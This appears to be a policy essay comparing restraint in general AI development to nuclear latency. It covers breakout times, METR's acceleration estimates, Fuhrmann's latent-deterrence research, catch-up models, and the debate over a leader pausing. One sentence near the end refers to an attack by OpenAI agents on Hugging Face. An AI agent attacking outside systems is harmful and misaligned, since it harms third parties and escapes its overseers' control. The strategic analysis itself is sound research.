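A capable AI model can help build its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the progress from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that research becomes ten times as productive along the way, that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. On these assumptions, the first half takes about 15 months and the second about three. Most of the speedup comes from the AI models, since by the same formula the second half would still be about three times as fast as the first if compute stayed constant.

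An actor that stopped halfway and expected the second half to take as long as the first would think it was 15 months from finishing when it was about three months away. The tenfold productivity gain is an assumption, though, and a smaller gain would make the two halves closer in length. The nearer an actor already is to general AI, the more this assumption matters when setting limits by breakout time.

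There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. After an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. They now see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down.

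METR also tracks the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that models can complete successfully half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. If a hedger shelved its best model for a year while a rival continued at that rate, the rival's models could handle tasks ten times as long as the shelved one could. The rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

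The trend may apply less well to real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam adds that the gap is growing, so a rival's lead in actual research might widen more slowly than METR's trend implies.

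A hedger with a stored model could use the same effect. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. The hedger could set many copies to work on research from the first day of a breakout, before it had assembled a cluster for training. How far this would take it without more chips is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that acceleration can sustain itself on fixed compute only if AI both takes over more research tasks and gets more work out of each chip. Without the gains per chip, the chips have to spread ever more thinly across the tasks AI takes over, and the tasks that still need people hold up the rest if AI doesn't take over more of them.

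Tadepalli estimates that both kinds of progress are just about fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but it did so in only 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was again the rate of efficiency gains. The acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the compute that training and experiments need, which could be the real limit for a hedger with ageing chips.

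### Why the range is wider than for uranium

In February 2020, after the United States had left the nuclear deal and Iran had begun to exceed its limits, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The top of that range is only 1.5 times the bottom, because international inspectors reported Iran's centrifuges and stocks every quarter and analysts had years of data on how well the machines worked. Physics also fixes the amount of work a bomb requires, so it doesn't change from year to year.

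With AI, the work required is the least certain number in the calculation. If it is uncertain by a factor of 100, and efficiency improves between threefold and sixfold a year, then after two years the longest plausible training time is 400 times the shortest. The time needed to make a decision and obtain chips sets a minimum for the total, but nothing sets a similar maximum. No inspectors publish counts of each developer's chips or report what the chips are used for. Experts also have no agreed test for general AI, so they could disagree about whether an actor had already built it, whereas an inspector can weigh 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

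## How an unbuilt capability can deter, and what the nuclear record shows

The prospect of a breakout may restrain a rival even if nobody can say exactly how long the breakout would take. States without nuclear weapons have tried to use this effect for decades. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that if anyone attacked his country, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a world war would follow. He added that whether Yugoslavia ever started to build a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had no bomb, but by 1966 it had research reactors and a small plant near Belgrade that could extract plutonium.

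The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that deterrence needs both a threat and a promise, because a threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only if he expects to be safe when he stops. A state without a bomb often finds the promise harder to make believable, because the nuclear plants that back up its threat also suggest that it may build a bomb anyway.

Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in the decade that followed, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because perhaps nobody had planned to attack. Most evidence on deterrence has the same problem.

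### Three ways to deter without a bomb

Fuhrmann sets out his theory of latent deterrence in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of *Influence Without Arms*. The mildest threat he describes, *deterrence by proliferation*, is to build a bomb and keep it. A new bomb hurts a rival even if nobody uses it. The rival can no longer invade without risking a nuclear strike, it has to live with the danger of accidents, and its leaders may have to explain at home why they allowed it.

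A state can try to discourage others from arming by threatening to arm in response. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would obtain nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Most observers believe that Israel had assembled its first bomb by 1967. The threat did not stop Israel, and Egypt never built a bomb of its own.

In *deterrence by delayed attack*, the state goes a step further and threatens to build a bomb and then use it. Japan's delay might be short. The American Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could have a crude bomb within a year, and other estimates range from less than six months to two years. In a war that lasted longer than that, Japan could strike back with a weapon it did not have at the start. Some wars last long enough. President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert over Vietnam about four years after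 the first American combat troops arrived there.

In *deterrence by doubt*, a state has no bomb but its rivals are not sure of that. Iraq began a crash programme after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, feared that Iraq might already have one, but the coalition still attacked. Its ground offensive began on 24 February 1991 and freed Kuwait within four days, several weeks before Iraq's target date.

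### Why the threats are weak, and what strengthens them

All of these threats face problems of delay, cost and provocation, and delay weakens them in several ways. For example, an attacker may not think of a state without a bomb as a nuclear danger. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, thought it would be imprudent to rely on every government to look that far ahead.

An attacker that does look ahead may expect to win before its target can build a bomb. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month. A state facing such a quick conquest would need a bomb within days, and Fuhrmann doubts that any state without nuclear weapons could build one that fast.

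Even a punishment that is certain deters less if it comes years later, perhaps when the leader who provoked it has left office. Delay matters most for the threat to build general AI because that punishment is modest, whereas a nuclear strike would be horrific whether it came next week or in eighteen months.

The threats are also expensive to carry out. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A state that builds a bomb today may face sanctions and lose allies as well. It can carry out the threat only once, since few states give up a bomb after building it.

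The capacity to build a weapon may also provoke rivals. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. Two rivals that could build weapons but haven't might also rush to arm, each afraid the other would do so first.

The same fear is a common objection to using latency for disarmament. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the means to rebuild them. He expected this to deter aggression as well as before while lowering the risk of accidental war. Kenneth Waltz, a leading international relations theorist, opposed the idea because he thought states would rush to rearm to keep anyone else from gaining even brief superiority.

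Schell's proposal is probably the closest nuclear parallel to mutual restraint between countries that already have powerful general models. No nuclear powers have tried it together, so their history cannot show whether it would work.

Fuhrmann's remedies are a short lead time, high stakes and visible restraint. A working plant for making fissile material shortens the lead time most, because countries have needed about six years on average to show they could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and ten to produce significant quantities of fissile material. Only seven of the eighteen countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges succeeded.

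A working plant also draws rivals' attention to the danger. In the early 1980s Belgium could perhaps have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina, but only Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material. Other governments worried about Argentina, but there is no sign that they worried about Belgium.

High stakes make a threat believable. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody would have expected Japan to respond by building a bomb, but it could believably threaten to build one if it were invaded.

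A state can show restraint by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting inspections, and avoiding work on explosives or test sites. The threats it can use depend on how much restraint its rivals see. If they believe that it is content without a bomb, they have a reason not to provoke it into building one, but they no longer suspect that it already has one. If they believe that it is racing for a bomb, doubt about whether it already has one may deter them, but the threat to build one loses its force because they expect the state to do so whatever they do. The threat of a delayed attack can work in either case.

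### What happened when states became latent

To test the theory, Fuhrmann and his collaborators compiled a list of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratories to commercial plants. In one test, they studied pairs of rival states between 1946 and 2010 to see how relations changed after one of them gained the ability to make fissile material. They measured relations by how similarly the two states voted at the United Nations, which political scientists often use to judge how closely countries' foreign policies align.

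Fuhrmann compared pairs of rivals in which one became latent with similar pairs in which neither did. A before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading, because relations between many rivals change at the same time, as they did when the Cold War ended. He used matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs resemble the pairs under study, and difference-in-differences to subtract the change in the comparison pairs. If voting similarity rose by 15 points in pairs where one rival became latent and by 5 points in the comparison pairs, the estimated effect of latency would be 10 points.

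A newly latent state's alignment with its rival improved by 8–12% for at least six years when the state showed restraint, but worsened by 10–32% when it was racing for a bomb.

Other tests in the book pointed the same way. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. The American allies among them also hosted more American troops, though only after a delay. States racing for a bomb got much less reliable protection and faced arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

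The finding on arms races matters most for an AI hedge because it concerns whether a rival builds the same thing. The voting result is less closely related to deterrence. States vote at the United Nations on many questions unrelated to a particular rivalry, and they give up little by voting, so two rivals could vote more alike without either becoming less willing to attack.

Selection is a more serious problem. States choose whether to become latent and whether to show restraint, and restraint is probably easier when relations are already improving. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between pairs of rivals, but it cannot remove an improvement in relations that begins at about the same time as the new plant. Similarly, a state may race for a bomb because relations are getting worse. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the conditions that led to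 these choices rather than from the choices themselves.

The sample is also small. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of the book in the *Journal of Peace Research*, thirteen of the 33 countries could make only laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and ten built nuclear weapons. The statistics cover many pairs of countries and many years, but they rest on the experience of these few countries, which are further divided by whether each was restrained at the time.

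Fuhrmann acknowledges another weakness in his statistics. His theory depends on what a latent state's rivals believed, but his data record what the state did. Even officials of one government could disagree, as some Israeli officials did with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about Iran's intentions. Fuhrmann therefore treats the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies.

Many of the cases show that leaders believed in latent deterrence. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 described nuclear latency as a source of bargaining power. Spanish officials in the 1980s thought their capacity to build a bomb deterred countries in North Africa. Before North Korea tested a weapon, its officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had seen the country's deterrent. But people who have paid for a capability have a motive to believe it works, even if it doesn't.

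Evidence from the other side would be stronger, and some of it is discouraging. During the Falklands War of 1982, American officials predicted that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine bomb virtually certain, but Britain defeated Argentina anyway. Together with the Gulf War, this suggests that officials do consider a latent capability during a crisis, as the theory requires, but that their side may not act differently as a result.

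### The sceptics and the case of Iran

Earlier statistical studies disagreed about whether latency protects a state at all. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced a dataset of latent states and found preliminary evidence that latency made a state less likely to be the target of a military dispute. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) used a different research design and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". It found no significant link between latency and being the target of a violent dispute. It also found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on latent states, and that latent states were more likely to start disputes themselves.

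Fuhrmann's later work offers a way to reconcile these results. If latency helps restrained states and harms those racing for a bomb, a study that groups them together may find an average effect near zero. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on sorting states correctly without knowing what later happened to them.

Iran is now the hardest case for the theory. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once argued that attacking Iran would be foolhardy after it had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle. Israel and the United States bombed the country in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 they launched a larger operation that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, calls this the "ultimate failure" of Iranian deterrence.

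In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Eric Brewer finds that Iran's security declined between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast about that work, he says he is confident that no country will see Iran as a model of latent deterrence. But Iran's security may also have declined because its allies weakened. The Lebanese group Hezbollah suffered heavy losses, and Syria's government fell in December 2024.

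The theory can account for Iran. A latent state that fails to convince its rivals of its restraint should expect preventive attack, and Iran failed to convince Israel. But this reasoning could become circular. If analysts judge restraint by whether a rival felt reassured, they can attribute every failure to a lack of restraint. A fair test would use signs that anyone could check before any attack, such as inspection results or the size of a uranium stockpile.

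In August 2026, Fuhrmann still thought some countries could make the strategy work. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed, because all three can make fissile material and few foreigners think they are building a bomb. All three are also American allies, so it is hard to tell whether a rival that leaves them alone fears a bomb they might build or the American forces already there.

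Japan also shows how restraint and credibility can conflict. An official at its defence ministry said he thought Japan would start to build nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, reports a survey in which most Japanese strategic experts and officials opposed getting the bomb. Their views could shift if South Korea got one or the United States reduced its military presence. This opposition makes Japan's restraint easy to believe, but it might also lead North Korea to doubt the official's threat.

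### What an AI hedge could deter

AI has no comparable record, so the argument must rest on the theory. An AI hedger might want to prevent a rival from racing to general AI, breaking an agreement, or using economic or military pressure to force concessions. The three mechanisms do not serve these aims equally well.

| Threat | What the rival would face | What it might deter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
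| To build general AI | A competitor with the same capability | A race, a serious breach, slow coercion | The answer may come too late |
| To build it and attack with it | Cyberattacks or new weapons, after a delay | Coercion | Uncertain harm; narrow systems might do as well |
| To leave doubt whether it exists | A possible hidden general model | Coercion or attack | It may look like a race or a breach |

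An AI hedger's most natural threat is to build general AI if its rival does so first. This works somewhat differently from the nuclear threat, because a neighbour's bomb is a new danger, whereas a competitor's general AI mostly takes away the benefit of having been first. Strategists call removing the benefit of an action deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response. There is also an element of punishment if a second project raises the risk of an accident that harms everyone, but the hedger would suffer too.

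Denial can deter only a rival that wants the lead. A government that wants general AI for medicine or economic growth could get much of the benefit even if others had it too. A government racing against a third country may hardly consider the hedger. North Korea probably knew that its first nuclear test in 2006 would make South Korea more interested in a bomb, but it was more worried about the United States. With three or more serious AI powers, one country's threat against another could fail for the same reason.

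A threat to break out of an agreement is hard to believe when it is out of proportion to the breach. A large secret training run might convince everyone that the other party would break out in response, but a run slightly over an agreed limit would not, just as a brief violation of Japanese airspace did not make a Japanese bomb likely. A rival could exploit this with a series of small breaches, none of them worth ending the agreement over. A smaller threat, such as exceeding the limit by the same amount, would probably be easier to believe, but it would also let both sides move towards general AI a step at a time.

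Coercion is the case that most resembles the nuclear record, at least while neither side has general AI. Sanctions and blockades usually take months to work, which could give the hedger time to build it. Fuhrmann similarly argues that nuclear latency offers little protection from a rapid invasion, but that many countries worry about less extreme threats. If the coercing state already had general AI, the hedger would have to catch up before it could carry out its threat.

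The threat of a delayed attack is much weaker with general AI than with nuclear weapons. General AI is not itself a weapon, so the hedger would have to use it to carry out cyberattacks or design arms, and a rival with its own systems might be able to defend itself. Neither side could estimate the damage beforehand, whereas everyone knows roughly what a nuclear bomb does to a city. A state that wants to threaten cyberattacks could also build a narrow system to carry them out, which narrow-only restraint allows.

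### When the second to build may be too late

The Soviet Union obtained its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, and from then on it felt less vulnerable to the United States. The Soviet bomb was useful despite the American head start, because a bomb that can reach a city is dangerous however many bombs the other side has, as long as the other side cannot destroy it first.

General AI may not have this property, because much of its value in a conflict depends on how it compares with the opponent's. A leader whose systems have improved for another year might invent more, produce more and block most attacks. It could also use that year to sabotage the follower's project. A hedger that finished second might have general AI and still be unable to resist the leader's demands. Whether a lead would become decisive depends on how fast it grows and how quickly rivals can copy the leader's advances.

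A simple calculation shows what this does to deterrence. Suppose a rival would gain 10 from a race that the hedger fails to answer in time, and lose 5 if the hedger does answer in time, because the rival would have paid for the race and won no lead. If *q* is the chance of a timely answer, racing pays when

10 × (1 − *q*) − 5 × *q* > 0

This is true when *q* is below two thirds. Suppose also that the rival thinks the response window is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 24 months, and that the hedger needs a month to notice the race.

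The earlier worked example gave two breakout times, 166 days and 295 days. With the shorter one, the hedger answers after about six and a half months, which has an 83% chance of being soon enough, so the rival holds back. With the longer one, the answer takes nearly eleven months, the chance falls to about 63%, and the rival races. A short breakout time doesn't help much if the rival doubts the hedger's will. If the rival sees only an even chance that the hedger would act, the chance of a timely answer, *q*, is about 42% even with the shorter time.

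The inputs are invented, and the 166 and 295 days depend on a guess about how much computing general AI needs. Still, the example shows why a few months' delay may matter more in AI than in most nuclear threats, where a delay weakens the punishment but does not usually cancel it. The exception is rapid conquest, in which the defender loses before it can arm. If general AI gives the first builder a decisive lead within months, an AI hedger is in much the same position as a country that expects to be overrun.

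The position may often be better than that. The rival can't be sure that its lead will become decisive either, and a moderate chance of spending a fortune and gaining nothing may be enough to deter it. Some of the states most likely to hold back from general AI as a hedge also have nuclear weapons already. Even a very capable rival would hesitate to push such a state too far, unless the rival's AI could find or disable those weapons. Fuhrmann, asked about AI in a talk, thought that any technology would probably be destabilising if it made a country less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. A nuclear-armed hedger might therefore be able to tolerate coming second for as long as its ability to retaliate was secure, but a hedger without nuclear weapons would lack that protection.

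### Doubt about a hidden model

Doubt about whether a hedger has a hidden capability should be easier to create with AI than with a bomb. Enriching uranium takes a plant, and American intelligence knew about Iran's enrichment plant at Qom for three years before the United States revealed it in 2009. Stored weights and how chips are used are much harder for outsiders to see. If a hedger had a large data centre, some of its rivals would suspect it of having a secret general model even if it never hinted at one.

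Such a suspicion might make a rival more careful about attacking or coercing the hedger, but it might not last. A bomb can deter while in storage, whereas general AI has to run before it is of much use. If years went by with no unusual discoveries or products from the hedger, rivals would probably conclude that it had no secret model, or that the model was nothing special.

Doubt about what a rival has built is also more alarming with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state that suspects a hidden bomb has a reason not to attack and usually has time to think. If it suspects a hidden general model, it may decide that it is already behind and that every month of waiting makes things worse. It would then start the race the hedger wanted to prevent. Under an agreement, the same suspicion would amount to an accusation of cheating.

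A hedger that mainly wants to prevent a race should therefore try to remove doubt. Fuhrmann reaches the same conclusion about nuclear arms races. He thinks that only the threat to build can work there, and only if the state is convincingly holding back from building. Japan can open its plants to international inspectors, and no credible analyst believes it has a secret bomb. An AI hedger could open its data centres too, but inspectors who found nothing there would still not know whether someone had kept a copy of a model elsewhere.

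## How long a leader can hold back while a rival keeps building

A state that holds back alone doesn't have to wonder whether its rival is building general AI, because the rival never agreed to stop. It has to know how long it can wait before it must build too. Its hedge works only if

warning delay + decision delay + breakout time < time until the rival's lead becomes unrecoverable

The times on both sides of this condition start when the rival reaches a milestone the state cannot ignore, such as a model that can do most AI research without people. The warning delay is the time the state takes to notice. The decision delay is the time its leaders then take to agree on a response. The earlier sum for breakout time included the decision delay, but this condition counts it separately.

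Suppose the state needs two months to notice, two to decide and six to build, and the rival's lead becomes unrecoverable once 12 months have passed. The state finishes in month 10. If its legislature takes five months to decide, it finishes in month 13, too late even with chips and staff ready. Now suppose instead that each step independently has a one in four chance of taking twice as long. Doubling even a two-month step brings the total to 12 months, which is too late. The hedge therefore works only if all three steps go to plan, which happens 42% of the time.

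A month saved is worth the same whichever step it comes from, so better intelligence about the rival's progress might save time more cheaply than another 100,000 idle chips.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

A leader that stops building has some time before its rival catches up. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the gap is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would leave less and less to copy.

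The economist Li Gan turns this idea into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount, a, through its own research, and a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains through diffusion. When the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

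G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. Suppose that both countries were advancing by one point a month at that moment, with the follower six points behind. The follower got 0.2 of its monthly point from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so u is 4 and δ is about 13%. By the formula, the follower catches up in 12 months, twice the original six-month lag. It closes about four of the six points in the first six months, but by then its pace has fallen by more than half, and the last two points take another six months.

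How long a leader can hold back depends on the follower's own research. A follower that does any research of its own eventually passes a halted leader, and it does so sooner the less it depends on copying. If it could only copy, it would get ever closer without passing. In Gan's full model, where AI also speeds up research, a follower that gets 41% of its progress from copying catches up in 7.6 months, and one that gets none that way catches up in six.

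The 12 months are an assumption, however. Gan took the six-month lag and the one-year catch-up time from AI Futures Project and derived the 81% diffusion share from them. In the simpler version above, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. Nobody seems to have measured the real share. *America First*, a newsletter post on slowing American AI, suggests finding out how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown.

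If the share is as high as Gan's model implies, the leader can lengthen its grace period by making its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through chip export controls, raises it to 13.5 months.

How much the pause improves safety depends on whether the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's programme. Gan's scenario assumes a very dangerous technology. If the first country can end that danger, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 29% when the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If the other programme continues, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

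### The least a leader must do to stay ahead

A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. If it advances at a steady pace ν, the gap moves towards (ν − a)/δ, so the follower never overtakes it as long as ν is at least a, the pace of the follower's own research. In the example, a is 0.2 points a month. If the leader advanced at 0.4 points a month, the gap would settle at 1.5 points. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about five months.

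In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. A leader at full speed spends half its compute on research, and its pace rises with the square root of that compute. It therefore needs 0.131² × 50%, or about 0.86% of its compute, to stay ahead. The table gives the model's results for several such shares. The last column shows how long the leader could halt at its most exposed moment before the follower caught up.

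| Compute spent on general research | What happens to the lead | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| None | The follower passes after 12 months | None left |
| 0.5% | The follower passes after about 20 months | None left |
| 0.85% | The leader finishes just ahead, after about 47 months | None left |
| 2.5% | The leader stays ahead | 2.9 months |
| 5% | The leader stays ahead | 4.5 months |
| 50% (full speed) | The leader finishes after 18 months | 9.9 months |

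The share is below 1% partly because the model assumes that the leader's compute doubles every six months. After 47 months the leader has about 225 times its starting compute, so 0.85% of it is nearly twice the original fleet. The share is also small because the model assumes that pace rises with the square root of compute. If pace rose in direct proportion to compute, the same speed would take about 6.5% of the leader's compute.

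An actor that ran such a programme would no longer be following narrow-only restraint. Its models would keep improving until they surpassed human scientists in every field, but more slowly than they could have, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

A narrow-only actor belongs in the first row of the table. It could have a few researchers reproduce other people's published methods at small scale, which would help preserve their judgement and might speed up a restart. But this wouldn't hold off the follower, because in the model only real gains in capability do that.

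### What changes for a narrow-only actor

The model assumes that a leader that stops can return to full speed as soon as it decides to, and that its staff have worked on general models throughout, if only on their safety. These assumptions are optimistic for a narrow-only actor, whose skills may have faded and which has to assemble a cluster and train a model before it has anything new. In the earlier worked example, a breakout took between 166 and 295 days, including a month to decide. With a 12-month grace period, the actor would have to start within two to six and a half months of stopping to finish before its rival passed it.

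A leader that is passed while it waits may still finish first. Gan considers a leader that waits for 36 months. The follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader resumes with 64 times as much compute as it had when it stopped.

That last condition would be hard for a narrow-only actor to meet, because revenue from its narrow products would have to pay for a fleet that doubled every six months. If the fleet instead stayed at its original size during the pause and grew again only after the restart, the same equations imply that the leader would need 18 months to finish. It would finish in month 54, and the follower in about month 48.

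The model is too harsh in one respect, because it allows only the follower to copy. A leader that has fallen behind could also learn from its rival's published papers and models. With the numbers in the simple example, it would halve the gap about every five months if it could match the rival's own research and copy as easily as the rival once did.

A leader that held back and fell behind might find less to copy from its rival, though. Chinese developers have often published their weights, but according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, they now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. A country that had just taken the lead would have even more reason to do so.

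### A moving target

The standard a nuclear hedger has to meet stays the same over time. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the first bombs contained no computing equipment. A bomb built to the same standard today would still be enough.

An AI hedger has to catch up with a rival that keeps advancing. If it is 12 months behind and advances one and a half times as fast as its rival, it catches up after 24 months. If it is only 10% faster, it needs ten years, and if it is no faster, it never catches up. Unlike a nuclear hedger, which can plan around its own breakout time, an AI hedger therefore also has to forecast its rival's speed.

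A leader that holds back may not need to catch up fully with its rival. General AI that is a year out of date could still run an economy, and perhaps defend a country adequately. Whether that is enough depends on what the rival can do with its lead.

### When a lead becomes unrecoverable

American officials often talk as if the first country to build general AI wins for good. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

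One argument for this view is that a lead may compound. Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this loop will speed up as models do more of the research. A hedger that starts a year later may then fall further behind even as it tries to catch up.

The other part is military. Goldstein and Salib write that a country that alone had general AI could set the equivalent of millions of top scientists to work on hypersonic missiles or biological weapons, fly millions of autonomous combat drones, and overwhelm its enemies' cyber defences. It might also be tempted to attack before anyone else caught up. Anthropic expects a government to be able to deploy a new capability in "weeks, not years".

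Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this is far too fast. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than in striking new weapons. Even AI-assisted software work needs reorganisation, and an army or an economy would have far more to reorganise. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up what the AI had produced.

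If Ding is right, a hedger could have years to respond to a rival's better model. But his evidence comes from technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption, such as generators. General AI might plan a factory's reorganisation and write the software for it. A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers very rapid improvement. That seems fair, although factories, training and procurement would still take time.

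Nuclear weapons can protect a hedger that comes second only if they survive the rival's AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, has argued that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. The weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Many are on submarines, and physics limits how far usable engine sound travels through rough seawater.

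A nuclear power that felt threatened could also protect its arsenal by giving more commanders the authority to launch, or by building a system that fires automatically if its leaders die. Goldstein and Salib warn that these measures would greatly increase the risk of an accidental launch.

Even with a secure nuclear arsenal, a country that lost the race would be much worse off. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib expect a country with superior AI to win more proxy wars. They think the United States could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

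How long a leader can hold back depends on what it wants to protect. A nuclear power concerned only with its own survival may be able to wait years, but one that wants to protect distant allies or its share of world markets probably has much less time.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, suggests judging a lead by specific questions, such as whether it can overcome the other side's countermeasures and whether it will outlast the next model release. A leader that is holding back would need to answer such questions to decide how long it can wait, since a rival's benchmark ranking does not show what it could do in a war.

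### The case against holding back

If a lead can become decisive quickly, a leader might do better to extend it than to use it up by holding back. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and block large-scale distillation.

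The paper doesn't discuss building only narrow AI, but its reasoning counts against that policy. If China had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, its government would have had first use of a system that could find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models early and governments hesitate to regulate. A leader that stopped building general AI would create such a race as its rival caught up.

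Politicians have made the argument more bluntly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

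In an interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the argument that China would overtake a slower America "absolutely correct", but suggested that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for slower progress, partly because of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bauschard reports that he still thought democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. In November, he still described stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

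AI Futures Project gives several replies to the claim that slowing down would let China win. The United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. China might choose to slow down too, since it also wants AI development to be safe. A slower leader leaves less for others to distil or steal. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. A country that slowed its research while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead.

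The argument about theft is strong while security is poor, and it also applies to an actor that builds only narrow AI. The argument about speeding up again is weaker for such an actor than for a developer that has only slowed down, because the actor would have to restart a general AI programme rather than accelerate an existing one.

Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This offers some support for restraint, because a leader with that much more hardware would have a better chance of recovering lost ground, as in Gan's 36-month case. Export controls and a hedge could therefore work together, if the leader kept buying chips. Ding also doubts that a large lead necessarily makes AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety.

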